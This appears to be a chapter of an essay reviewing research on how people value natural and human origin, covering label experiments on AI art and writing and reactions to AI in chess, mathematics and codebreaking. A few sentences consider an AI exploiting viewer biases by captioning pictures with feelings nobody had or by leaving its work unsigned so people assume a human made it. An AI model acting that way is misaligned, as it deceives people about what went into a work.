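Most experiments on natural origins have been about things people eat and drink. Paul Rozin and colleagues published two studies in 2004, one with undergraduates and one with a representative group of American adults. People preferred natural products to artificial ones, more strongly for foods than for medicines, and often gave health as the reason. When they were told that the artificial product was just as healthy or, for medicines, just as effective, the great majority of those who had preferred the natural version still did. A majority of them still preferred it when told that the two were chemically identical.

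Rozin calls reasons like health "instrumental" and the rest "ideational", meaning that people think natural things are morally or aesthetically better. When he and his colleagues pressed people on their instrumental reasons, many said that natural is "just better". Because people were told to assume that the natural and artificial versions were chemically identical, this is stronger evidence that they value natural origin than an ordinary label effect would be. Some may not have believed this, since shoppers have good reason to distrust a company that says its additive is the same as the real thing.

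In medicine, people's preference for natural products clearly depends partly on beliefs about consequences. Rozin, Sydney Scott and a colleague found that people favour natural products more for preventing an illness than for curing one, apparently because they expect them to be safer and weaker. When the researchers described the natural products as riskier and more potent, the pattern reversed. Scott and Rozin argue in *Actually, natural is neutral* that neither theory nor evidence supports the widespread belief that natural things are better for human welfare. If they are right, an AI that cared only about people's health would have no general reason to prefer natural products.

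Another of Rozin's experiments comes close to testing Elliot's restoration thesis, using minerals in water instead of sand dunes. He questioned people waiting at Philadelphia's main train station, 97 of them about water and 99 about tomato paste. They rated naturalness from 0, like a plastic toy car, to 100, like a tree on a mountain peak that no human has ever visited. The items included spring water containing a few minerals, the same water with the minerals removed, and the same water with the minerals removed and then put back.

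The water with its minerals restored was identical to the original, but people rated it about 29 points less natural. Adding minerals to pure spring water and then removing them lowered its rating by about 31 points. Adding sugar to tomato paste and then removing it, or removing sugar and then putting it back, lowered the rating by about 20 points. Reversing the change didn't make the products seem more natural. If anything, people rated them slightly lower than products that were still altered, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

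So these travellers agreed with Elliot that a perfect restoration doesn't restore naturalness. But Rozin also asked them to rate how acceptable each product was from 0 to 100, and the restored water lost only 5 to 8 points, while the tomato paste lost about 15. People could regard the water as much less natural and still be nearly as willing to drink it, so an AI that asked only whether something was natural would overestimate how much they minded.

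The kind of interference also mattered more than the amount. In earlier work, Rozin found that people rate a cocker spaniel as only modestly less natural than a wolf, although breeders have changed it enormously. Inserting a single gene lowered an organism's rating far more, and it hardly mattered which species the gene came from. This fits Katz's ranking of ways to bring back wolves, in which he also judged the method rather than the resulting wolves.

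Nobody at the station rated a restored forest, and people may care far more about the history of a valley than about the history of their drinking water. A survey comparing restored habitats with undisturbed ones would test Elliot's claim more directly. The evidence from other countries is also limited. Rozin and colleagues found that people in the United States and five European countries have almost entirely positive associations with the word "natural". When asked what the word means, Americans and Europeans most often say that nobody has processed the thing or added anything to it, according to *Are additives unnatural* (2017). Rozin called for tests outside the developed West.

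### Leaving the experience machine

Philosophers long assumed that nearly everyone would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine, and in a 2014 study by the philosopher Dan Weijers, 84 per cent of people did refuse. It is less certain that they refused because they cared about reality.

In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario. He asked people to imagine learning that they had been living in an experience machine all along, and asked whether they would unplug. In one version life outside would be worse than the life they knew, in another it would be better, and in two others he didn't tell them which. Only about half chose to leave, even when life outside would be better. If contact with reality were what mattered most to people, a large majority should have left, at least when they had no reason to fear what was outside.

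De Brigard concluded that people are averse to giving up the life they have had so far, whether it is real or virtual, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that aversion to risk may also influence the choice. Studies in which people advise somebody else support these explanations, since some who refuse the machine for themselves would still tell a stranger to enter it permanently. Some defenders of Nozick have replied that trained philosophers are better judges of such cases.

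The reversal shows that refusing to plug in is poor evidence of a concern for reality, but not that people are indifferent to reality. If attachment to the status quo were the whole explanation, hardly anyone would leave a pleasant life for an unknown one, but about half of De Brigard's participants were willing to. The difference between his figure and Weijers's doesn't measure how much reality matters, because they asked different people about different scenarios.

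In 2011, Basil Smith criticised the experiments for their small samples and lack of procedural detail. He also objected that De Brigard's story treats relationships differently from Nozick's. In De Brigard's story, someone who unplugs loses everybody they have ever known, whereas Nozick did not say clearly whether people could keep the experience of their friendships inside the machine. Smith's own experiments suggest that this difference makes status quo bias look stronger than it is.

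If Smith is right, some of those who chose to stay plugged in were more like the children who wanted their own bear back than like people who can't be bothered to change banks. They were attached to particular companions with whom they seemed to share a past. That past was an illusion, but it was the only one they had, and wanting to keep one's own life can itself be a way of valuing its history.

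This makes it harder for an AI to learn what people want by asking them, because the answer may depend on when it asks. For example, residents might refuse to let an AI replace a wild valley with a perfect copy, but if it replaced the valley without asking first, their grandchildren might refuse just as firmly thirty years later to have the copy removed.

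## Ratings and payments when people know a work is by AI

The machines in those experiments only copied or carried out what a person had designed, apart from the algorithm that designed some vases. AI systems can now produce the whole work, and researchers have run many label experiments, which compare how people rate the same story or picture depending on whether it is labeled as the work of a human or an AI.

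However, people give up nothing when they give a story a low rating. A reader might call a story soulless and still pay to find out how it ends. Fewer experiments have asked people to give up money or time, and the results look quite different.

### The same story with a different author

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 people, meaning that the researchers filed their plans before collecting the data. Most participants read a short poem or story written by ChatGPT. Those who thought an AI was involved rated it 6.2 per cent lower on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. At that average, a poem rated 5 out of 7 when readers think a person wrote it would get about 4.7 when they think an AI was involved.

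That penalty is small, but the researchers could not get rid of it. They switched the narration from the first person to the third, and replaced human characters with aliens, animals and robots. They asked some readers to judge coherence instead of artistry. Some people first read an article about how emotionally capable AI had become, and others read about an AI with a name and a gender. A few of these changes seemed to matter in one experiment, but none did so reliably. The researchers also told some readers that an AI had written prize-winning stories that were actually by humans. The penalty remained, and was nearly the same size for readers who thought a person had written the story with an AI's help.

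Artists who use AI as a tool might still count as authors under Irvin's test, but these readers gave them little credit for their part in the work. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* describes a similar bias in visual art, though people valued the human artist's part more if they had first considered pictures that an AI made alone.

Of the explanations that Raj and his colleagues tested, perceived authenticity did best. In every experiment that measured it, readers found the writing less authentic when they thought an AI had written it, and once the researchers allowed for this statistically, the remaining penalty was no longer significant. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, says that this explains the low ratings. It is a weaker explanation than it looks, because calling a poem inauthentic may be little more than another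 way of saying that a machine wrote it. If readers objected to a machine pretending to have feelings, one would also expect first-person poems to suffer clearly more than third-person ones, and they didn't do so consistently. (Perceived effort accounted for the penalty in some of the experiments too, as the effort heuristic would predict.)

The results for pictures are less uniform. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025), a meta-analysis, found that knowing AI had played a part in a picture had a small negative effect on what people perceived in it (6 studies) and on their emotions and valuations (27 studies), and a moderate negative effect on the knowledge and meaning they found in it (26 studies). The size of the bias varied with people's age, which may reflect a generational shift, and with the style of the art and the setting in which people saw it. So much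 variation remained unexplained that the bias is unlikely to be a fixed feature of how people respond to art. If designers wrote the current bias into an AI's objective, the AI might keep protecting people from AI involvement in art after they had stopped minding it.

The larger effect on meaning fits three experiments in *Where does the bias begin?* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026). All the pictures were made by AI, and people in an earlier test couldn't reliably tell that they were. The label "AI-generated" lowered ratings much less when viewers had to remember a four-digit number while they looked, which left them little attention for interpretation. It also lowered ratings less when a caption of about thirty words helped viewers interpret the picture. People apparently mark AI art down mostly when they stop to ask what it means and suspect that it means nothing.

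An AI could exploit this finding by writing thoughtful captions for its own pictures. A caption about how the colours work together would be harmless enough. But a caption describing a grief that nobody felt would mislead viewers about what went into the picture, which is Dutton's complaint about forgeries.

### When nobody knows who made it

When works aren't labelled as human or AI-made, people often like AI's work at least as much as human work. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025) paired 50 paintings by well-known artists with 50 pictures in similar styles from the image generator DALL·E 2. Without mentioning AI, they asked 127 people which picture in each pair they liked more. People chose the AI's picture significantly more often than the painter's, by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely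 people's scores vary).

The comparison favoured the AI in some ways. The paintings were lesser-known works, the researchers hand-picked DALL·E 2's pictures to exclude obvious failures, and every image was only 200 pixels square, so nobody could see much brushwork. But DALL·E 2 is now an old system, and a current one would presumably do better. *The Creativity of AI* compared commissioned drawings with AI versions of them, and found that people thought the AI's drawings more creative and bid more for its landscapes.

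Van Hees and colleagues then asked 137 other people which picture in each pair came from a computer, and this second group did slightly better than chance. The AI pictures that the first group liked most tended to be the easiest for the second group to spot. So the first group doesn't seem to have preferred the AI pictures because they passed as human work. The features that made them recognizable as AI pictures may also have made them attractive.

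People don't usually think of their own favourites in that way, though. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a test that the blog Astral Codex Ten had run in 2024, in which 11,123 people tried to say which of 50 pictures were by humans. The median score was 60 per cent. Afterwards people named their favourite. They believed that a human had made it in 76.6 per cent of cases, whereas only 54.6 per cent of everyone else thought so of the same pictures. The difference was about as large when the favourite was really by an AI. (This is compatible with the result from van Hees and colleagues, who compared different pictures, while Chen and colleagues compared different people's views of the same one.)

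Among the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 per cent still chose an AI picture as their favourite, compared with 60 per cent of those with the highest opinion. In every group, between a third and two fifths of people had an AI favourite that they thought was made by a human, much as Abraham Bredius admired a forged Vermeer that he believed was real.

This may be because people enjoy a picture more when they think a person made it, or because they take their enjoyment as evidence that a person did. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. The more they liked a poem, the more likely they were to guess that a human wrote it, although they liked the AI's poems better on average. The order of the questions gives some support to the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first, because readers may have begun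 to suspect who wrote a poem from its opening line.

Either way, an AI that judged its pictures by how much people enjoyed them would do best to leave them unsigned, because people assume that a human made an unsigned picture. This is similar to the case of the grandson's forged note, except that nobody has to forge anything.

### Does the label change what people pay?

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. It was about a professor struggling with his novel and with the rise of AI. Half the readers knew that GPT-4 had written it, while the other half had every reason to think Brown had. The researchers stopped the story in the middle and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus people would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes, up to six, they would spend copying out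 text to read it. They then set the required amount at random, so that nobody could gain by understating what the ending was worth to them.

The readers who knew GPT-4 had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, with especially low marks for authenticity, atmosphere and literary merit. But the money and time they offered differed from the other group's by only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes, and they spent 2 per cent less time reading, and none of these differences was significant.

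Abel and Johnson also asked readers whether they would have offered a different amount if the other kind of author had written the story. Most said no, but 36.6 per cent said they would pay more for human writing. In this group, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but did not significantly change what people offered. One possible explanation is that they don't really care who writes their stories.

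The experiment doesn't quite support that conclusion. People who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered about 4.8 cents more for the ending. At that rate, the label's effect on ratings should have reduced offers by only about 1.3 cents, and a study of 654 people could easily miss a drop that small. The expected drop is about 2.4 cents among readers who said they preferred human writing, but there were only about 240 of them. So the ratings and the payments conflict less than they appear to. Abel and Johnson can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, that the label reduced offers by more than 0.18 standard deviations.

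Their design has other limits, most of which they point out themselves. The readers were already halfway through, and someone who would never have started a story by an AI may still want to know how this one ends. They decided in private, whereas people sometimes buy human work partly to be seen buying it. The price came out of their bonus, so the many who said they cared about writers' livelihoods had little reason to think that paying more would help a writer. Each person also saw only one story. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, found that people preferred human art when they had to choose between two pictures, but that ratings of single pictures could miss this preference. Shoppers choosing between a human's novel and an AI's may therefore care more about who wrote it than Abel and Johnson's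 readers did.

In one of their 16 experiments, Raj and his colleagues also asked people whether they would give up a 10-cent bonus to read another piece. The AI label made no significant difference. But in that experiment the label didn't clearly lower ratings either, except when the AI had a name and a picture, so the result adds little evidence about whether the label affects what people will pay.

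Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, dealt with several of these problems by setting up a small market in computer games. Amateurs and creative professionals designed games by sending three rounds of messages to an AI coding agent, and an AI designed others by itself. Buyers said how much they would pay, up to a dollar, to play each game for at least a minute instead of the plain version it was based on. In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the humans'. The professionals' games, taken alone, also did worse than the AI's.

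Telling buyers whether a human or an AI had designed each game barely changed their offers. Across the studies, they offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nearly all of them could recall the label afterwards, so they hadn't overlooked it. Telling buyers whether their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

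The weakness of this market is that people contributed little to its human games. The amateurs wrote an average of 60 words of messages per game, and the AI agent wrote all the code. Someone who loves handmade things has little reason to pay extra for that. Raj and his colleagues had also found that readers penalised human work done with an AI's help about as much as work by an AI alone. If game buyers feel the same way, both labels would have put them off equally, and Conlon and Schwardmann would have found no difference even among people who cared a good deal about human origin. Their results are better evidence about how people value work by someone directing an AI than about how they value work made by hand.

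In one survey, *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, though none of them actually had to pay.

### What a higher price is for

Outside the laboratory, buyers have long paid more for handmade goods. Abel and Johnson note that these cost more than machine-made ones even when they work no better. *Human-made vs. AI-generated* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments in which people valued handmade goods more because they perceived effort and care in them, even when the quality was the same. People can have several reasons for paying these premiums besides valuing human origin itself.

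Diamonds are the clearest example, though of natural rather than human origin. A laboratory-grown diamond is chemically the same as a mined one and sells for a small fraction of the price. The value people place on natural origin doesn't explain the whole gap. Buyers also expect a laboratory diamond to lose its resale value because factories can always make more, and an engagement ring is partly a display of how much someone was willing to spend. The gap also grew as laboratory stones became cheaper to make, which doesn't necessarily mean that people came to value natural origin more.

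*What will be scarce?* (2026), by the economist Alex Imas, describes experiments in which people bid for art prints. When a print was the only copy instead of one of many, bids rose by 44 per cent if a human had made it but by only 21 per cent if an AI had. Imas thinks people see anything an AI makes as reproducible, however many copies exist. People may therefore pay more for human art partly because they want to own what others can't have. In an earlier experiment, Imas and Kristof Madarasz found that people offered roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others, chosen at random, couldn't get it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't offering more to impress anyone.

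Sometimes people are showing off when they prefer human work. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* recalls economist Thorstein Veblen's comparison of two spoons that look the same, one handmade and one machine-made. Veblen thought that people admire the handmade spoon largely because it costs more. An unusual origin can also be worth money for its novelty. According to Columbia Business School, a robot's portrait of computer scientist Alan Turing sold for $1.08 million, but that sale doesn't show that collectors prefer art made by robots.

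Concern for artists is another motive. Among Abel and Johnson's readers who said they would pay more for human writing, 81.1 per cent said that it was more meaningful, 63.9 per cent mentioned writers' livelihoods, and 32.5 per cent had ethical or environmental objections to AI. When Christie's auctioned AI art in 2025, artists objected to the use of their work as training data (*Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art*, 2025). An AI company could answer many of these complaints by paying artists and asking their permission, but that wouldn't satisfy the readers who said human writing was more meaningful, because they object that no person meant anything by the story.

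Sales of AI music and pictures are even harder to interpret. If listeners don't know that a song is by an AI, playing it doesn't show that they prefer AI music to human music. If they do know, they may choose it because it is cheap or because there is so much of it. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, model a market for creative goods in which the outcome depends on AI's advantages in both cost and quality. AI could win most of the sales in such a market even if every buyer would have preferred a human's work at the same price.

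A fair test would offer cheap objects of similar appeal, with no resale value, to buyers who decide in private. *Valuing AI Art* (2026), an experimental plan from June, comes close. It describes auctions of small art prints and of mugs with haiku on them, in which each bidder has £12 and knows whether the works are by humans or by an AI. The mugs are a good choice because hardly anyone buys a mug as an investment. The plan predicts lower bids for the AI's work. "No silver lining", an earlier laboratory experiment by the economists Tom Lane, Harry Pickard and Matthew Walker, reported that consumers were indifferent. In July 2026, they and Timo Heinrich followed it with *A Silver Lining?*, a paper on two kinds of product. The question mark in the title suggests that indifference may not be their final conclusion.

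### Certificates of human origin

If some buyers care, sellers can offer them a label. Campaigns such as Not by AI encourage people to mark their work as human. Whether such labels help depends on whether people rate AI work lower or human work higher, and the evidence is mixed. MIT Sloan reports a study by Yunhao Zhang and a colleague in which people who knew the source favoured human content but showed no aversion to AI content. Lim and colleagues found the reverse in an experiment with 618 viewers of short videos. The label "AI-generated" made people think the creator had put in less effort, but "human-made" had no more effect than having no label.

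Lim and colleagues explain this by saying that viewers assume a human made a video unless they hear otherwise, so a certificate only confirms what they already believed. The label effect was no larger among viewers who thought AI content had already spoiled their platform, although certificates might be expected to become more useful as AI videos crowd out the rest. Buyers may also pay for things other than effort.

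Columbia Business School suggests that human artists may be able to protect their prices by distinguishing their work clearly from AI's. That seems more likely to work for a painter whose customers visit the studio than for an artist whom buyers know only from a badge on a website. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly think that familiarity between maker and buyer might achieve what a label did not in their own market, where buyers never met the designers.

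### Where ratings and spending agree

Ratings and spending are fairly consistent on quality. The people who bought games thought the AI-made ones were more fun, more creative and more polished, and they offered more for them. Ratings and spending are less consistent on origin. An AI label lowers readers' ratings of a story, but nobody has yet clearly shown that it lowers what they will pay to read one. The sums involved were always small, and the link between ratings and bids can be weak even when all the works have the same origin. In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) had 117 people rate and bid for texts that were all by AI, and found no significant relation between their ratings of the style and their bids.

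An AI that relied only on ratings would probably overestimate how much the average reader minds a machine-made story. One that relied only on spending would make a worse mistake, because most of what people care about in a thing's origin isn't for sale. Imas mentions that Starbucks began hiring more baristas after deciding it had automated too much, and that its chief executive praised handwritten notes on cups. Customers may not care who made the coffee, but they seem to like being noticed. A grandson given a quilt by his grandmother wants more than to be noticed. He also cares that she made it, and you couldn't learn that from the price of quilts.

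The people who make things also have a stake in who does the work. Conlon and Schwardmann asked the human designers whether they would pay for a personal link to the game they had made, and 71.5 per cent said they would. Four fifths were at least moderately proud of their game. After watching the AI design a game, people made better games but took slightly less pride in them. If the AI designed all the games, buyers would get more for their money, but the designers would lose something most of them had been willing to pay for, and that loss would not appear in GDP.

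## Cases where machines or engineers have already taken over

The reactions in this section are messier evidence than those experiments, but they come from people who had more at stake than a few cents or a few minutes. Chess players have lived with stronger machines for almost thirty years. In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians and amateur codebreakers saw AI solve problems that some of them had worked on for years. The section also covers reactions to a company that says it has brought back an extinct wolf.

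### Chess and Go

Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, and a phone can now beat any grandmaster, but people still play chess. Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Many of those accounts must be dormant, but the site also had ten million active members on a single day in January 2023. The pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* probably explain much of this growth, so we can conclude only that stronger machines didn't prevent a boom. Go has had no comparable boom, and the number of players in Japan was already falling long before any program could beat a professional.

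Chess tournaments forbid players to get help from computers. The international federation, FIDE, also forbids them to carry phones during a game. In 2019 somebody photographed Igors Rausis, a grandmaster, using a phone in a toilet at a tournament in Strasbourg, and FIDE banned him for six years and took away his title. An engine's move is nearly always at least as good as the one it replaces, so the ban on computer help protects the human origin of the moves but somewhat lowers their quality.

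Fairness can't be the whole explanation for the ban on computer help in chess. If it were, as with a ban on bicycles in a marathon, people should be just as happy with chess in which both sides have a computer. Kasparov tried this in a 1998 match against Veselin Topalov in León, but the format never caught on. The main federation for correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about a move, allows engines, and its leading players now draw nearly all their games. Tournaments between engines produce the strongest chess ever seen, yet far fewer people watch them than watch human grandmasters. Suspense may be part of the explanation, since a long series of draws is dull, but spectators also seem to want what Dutton's listener wanted from a pianist.

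The rules didn't protect enough of what Lee Sedol valued in Go. Lee, one of the greatest players of his generation, lost 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016. When he retired in November 2019, he told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also been in a dispute with the Korean Go association. He played his farewell match against another program, HanDol. In 2024 he told the New York Times that he had no longer been able to enjoy the game.

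A stronger machine leaves a game intact, as Suits's definition implies, but Lee had wanted to be the best as well as to play. Tournament rules can't protect that ambition, because banning a program from tournaments doesn't make it any weaker. Most players never had that ambition. Someone who plays on a phone after work was always going to be worse than thousands of other people, so one more superior opponent changes very little.

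Human play has changed too. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a program to estimate the quality of 5.8 million moves that Go professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The moves became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Professionals also made more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these new moves were more often good ones. Part of the improvement comes from the method, because a player who memorised a program's usual openings would score well when a program judged the moves. The new moves suggest that professionals were not only copying, although a move with no earlier record in human play could still have come from a program. Lee thinks that people have lost much of the awe they used to feel for originality in Go.

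### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) suggests that mathematics has now had its own "Move 37" moment. The name comes from AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee, which commentators at first took for a mistake.

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the Lean community announced "full confidence" in the proof the next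 day. But Alpöge did not publish a full proof for people to read. He withheld the AI's 250,000-page written draft because he considered it "slop", according to Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge says he planned to combine two ideas from a simpler "toy" problem and steered the work towards a situation resembling it. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He describes the result as the loss of "a principal guiding light" for him, but also as part of a dawn across the sciences.

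People who wanted the answer now have it. Number theorists had proved many results by assuming the hypothesis is true, and those results no longer need that assumption. This gain doesn't depend on who found the proof.

Other mathematicians wanted to know *why* the hypothesis is true. Kevin Buzzard has spent years persuading mathematicians to use Lean. Seven weeks before the proof, he wrote on his blog that he was "extremely excited" about AI in mathematics (Xena, *To grieve, or not to grieve?*, 2026). He said this even though he had been working to translate Fermat's Last Theorem (FLT) into Lean and had titled his previous post "FLT: Anthropic has beaten me to it". But after Alpöge's announcement, he remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

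In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, which would mean that Alpöge and Claude haven't produced one. This looks like a dispute about a word, because the computer checks settle that the theorem is true. They also admit that mathematicians' own proofs are often full of gaps and small mistakes, so Claude's is better than most in at least one respect. Still, they are right that something is missing. In a lecture that summer, which McBurnett also quotes, Terence Tao had told mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first to solve a problem and more on digesting proofs, until each result has "its right proof rather than its first proof".

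The wish to understand is compatible with an AI doing nearly all the work. If Claude turned its 17 million lines into a clear argument of 200 pages, Buzzard could learn why the theorem is true, whoever wrote the pages. Alpöge predicts, in the statement Mowshowitz quotes, that the argument will be "massively simplified, likely immediately". People have to do the understanding themselves, but one person's understanding doesn't reduce anyone else's. So this wish gives little support to human-origin value, although mathematicians often voice it alongside their regret about machines.

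Better exposition will not help those who wanted people to *find* the proof. Cutts writes that mathematicians are used to being telescope and astronomer in one, and that AI is changing this. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) is subtitled "An existential crisis of a post". Buzzard thought the first four stages of grief, from denial to depression, were already well represented among his colleagues in October. Even Tao, who welcomes the new era, said "some things are being lost", referring to the heroic age of mathematics, when Andrew Wiles could work alone on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years.

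Alessandro Masullo has more reason for regret than most, because he can no longer be the person who settled the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz mentions that Masullo has been working on a different proof, in a 940-page manuscript that Masullo says is far from ready. If he finishes it, he will have found his own route to the theorem, and he might even give mathematicians a proof they can read.

These reactions may not last. They date from before the proof or from the first ten days after it, and they come from mathematicians who write for the public.

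### A list of unsolved ciphers

Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers. People used to solve such ciphers by hard work and luck. *Reconstruction of a Cipher used by Charles de Danzay*, posted on his blog Cryptiana in February 2026, describes one such success, in which Sergey Ryabov worked out the cipher in a French ambassador's letter of 1574 by finding a second letter with the solution in its margin. Tomokiyo was also on a team of three that deciphered a letter from the court of Louis XIV. In a report reproduced in Languagehat's *Perwich Letter Deciphered*, Ruth Selman, who had posted the letter as a challenge, describes finding two correct solutions in her inbox one morning, one from the team and one from Matthew Brown, who had worked alone.

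Then people with AI models solved most of Tomokiyo's list in about a month. Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read a letter from 1809 to one of Napoleon's generals. The model took six hours, and Church told the news agency AFP that he needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period (The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’*, 2026). Eren Bozbulut, 22, used several models to read five messages that a German agent in the United States had sent in 1944. According to Netzwoche's *Von Nazi-Spionen bis zum Zodiac-Killer* (2026), the key came from a Dutch prayer book, and the cryptologist Klaus Schmeh had been interested in the puzzle for years.

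Sometimes the person did even less. One user asked GPT-6 Astra only whether it could break any of the messages on a website about Enigma, the German cipher machine. The model picked a message, guessed that a place name appeared in it twice, and wrote software to simulate both Enigma and the machine that codebreakers had used against it. *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account by the site's experts, who were still going through the model's logs at the time of writing to find out exactly how it had broken the message.

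Tomokiyo told AFP that he was excited to see old problems solved but had "mixed feelings" because AI seemed to have solved them so easily. A fellow codebreaker had told him, "I feel useless." Church described "an unbelievable sense of satisfaction". It was his idea to try that letter, he spent several evenings on it, and he didn't have years of codebreaking practice that AI could make redundant. He might have been even more satisfied if he had broken the cipher by hand.

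Historians have gained, since they can now read letters they couldn't read before. It is harder to say what the hobbyists lost. A commenter on *Another Historic Cipher Falls to AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Church's write-up, where he says that a "patient specialist" could have solved the Napoleonic letter in 1970. Nobody had, and Church told AFP that historians often leave such letters alone because they have more important problems. It would be hard to argue that he took the letter from someone who was working on it. But just as a climber may be glad that some peaks are still unclimbed, a hobbyist may be glad that unsolved ciphers exist, even if she hasn't tried them yet.

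Anyone who avoids reading the published solutions can still break these ciphers for herself. Brown and the team each deciphered the letter from the court of Louis XIV without spoiling it for the other. A hobbyist who breaks Church's letter next year will get the same exercise, but she won't be able to tell a historian anything new. Each problem can be solved for the first time only once, and whoever does so takes that chance away from everyone else, including people who would have taken up the hobby in twenty years. Mathematicians can pose new problems, though an AI may well solve those first too, but nobody can write another letter from the court of Louis XIV. Tomokiyo expects a few of the ciphers on his list to remain unsolved for years because they give AI less material to work with.

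### Colossal's dire wolves

When a species is lost, people worry that a new animal can't take its place. In April 2025 Colossal Biosciences, an American company, presented three pups named Romulus, Remus and Khaleesi as the first dire wolves in more than 10,000 years. Its scientists had read ancient DNA from a tooth and a skull, made 20 edits to 14 genes in grey wolf cells, and cloned the cells, using domestic dogs as surrogate mothers. Colossal estimates that grey wolves and dire wolves share about 99.5 per cent of their DNA, which leaves about 12 million differences in a genome of some 2.4 billion letters.

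Beth Shapiro, Colossal's chief scientist, at first defended the name by arguing that an animal that looks like a dire wolf can count as one. In May 2025 she told New Scientist that the animals were grey wolves with 20 edits, though the company kept calling them dire wolves. The canid specialists of the International Union for Conservation of Nature concluded that they were neither dire wolves nor adequate stand-ins for them. This dispute is mostly about the animals' present qualities. Elliot imagined a restoration that no inspection could detect, but a genetic test could easily distinguish these pups from a dire wolf. Someone can therefore reject Colossal's claim without placing any value on natural origins.

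Even if engineers one day got an extinct species' whole genome right, the philosopher David Hull, author of *A Matter of Individuality* (1978), would still have denied that the species was back. He thought of a species as a particular lineage with a beginning and an end, so if an animal exactly like an extinct pterodactyl evolved again, it would belong to a new species. In *On the Authenticity of De-extinct Organisms, and the Genesis Argument* (2017), Douglas Campbell rejects the genesis argument that re-created animals are inauthentic because of how they came about, as Elliot thought restored landscapes were. Campbell replies that animals differ from landscapes because they have to reproduce and die. A species lasts only because its members keep copying their genes, and he thinks artificial copying preserves its authenticity just as well.

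This reply works well for an animal with a direct link to the old population. The bucardo, a wild goat of the Pyrenees, died out in 2000, and in 2003 Spanish scientists cloned the last one from her cells. It is natural to call the kid a bucardo, though it died within minutes from a lung defect. The reply seems weaker when the copying stops for ten thousand years and a laboratory resumes it from a computer file. Wolves also learn from older wolves, whereas people raised Colossal's pups. But even if Campbell is right about all such cases, he has shown only that the animals belong to the old species. They would still exist because people set out to produce them, and someone who loves wildlife for being outside human control could accept that they were real dire wolves and still think something was missing.

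Ronald Sandler, in *The Ethics of Reviving Long Extinct Species* (2014), thinks reviving such animals can be acceptable but is not a duty. He thinks they would be valuable mainly as scientific and technological achievements. If so, Colossal's pups have a kind of human-origin value, which is roughly the opposite of what people admire in a wild wolf. This value has to be weighed against the risks to the surrogate mothers and the clones, and against the loss of the world the dire wolves hunted in.

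Sandler also warned against promoting de-extinction as a major conservation strategy, because it doesn't stop species from dying out. Within days of Colossal's announcement, Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, wrote that de-extinction could be "a bedrock for modern species conservation" and praised innovation over regulation. This is close to what Light called malicious restoration, in which people use the promise of repair to excuse damage. The promise is especially weak here because Colossal can't yet make the animal it has named.

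### What people can do again

A chess player who loses can play again the next day, and the existence of a better player doesn't make the next game less worthwhile. This is probably why human chess has survived so well. Being the first to prove the Riemann hypothesis is a different kind of good because it can happen only once, and no rule like FIDE's could restore the chance once it is gone. Many people want both kinds of good. Lee loved Go and also wanted to be unbeatable at it, and a mathematician can enjoy proving things while hoping to prove something new.

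The survival of human chess is weak evidence that human mathematics will survive too. Professional chess players earn part of their living from an audience that likes to watch people compete. Universities pay mathematicians to teach and to find new results, and few people would pay to watch someone prove an old one. Mathematicians have also had only two weeks to get used to the proof, and a survey of chess players two weeks after Deep Blue's victory would have been a poor predictor of the next three decades.

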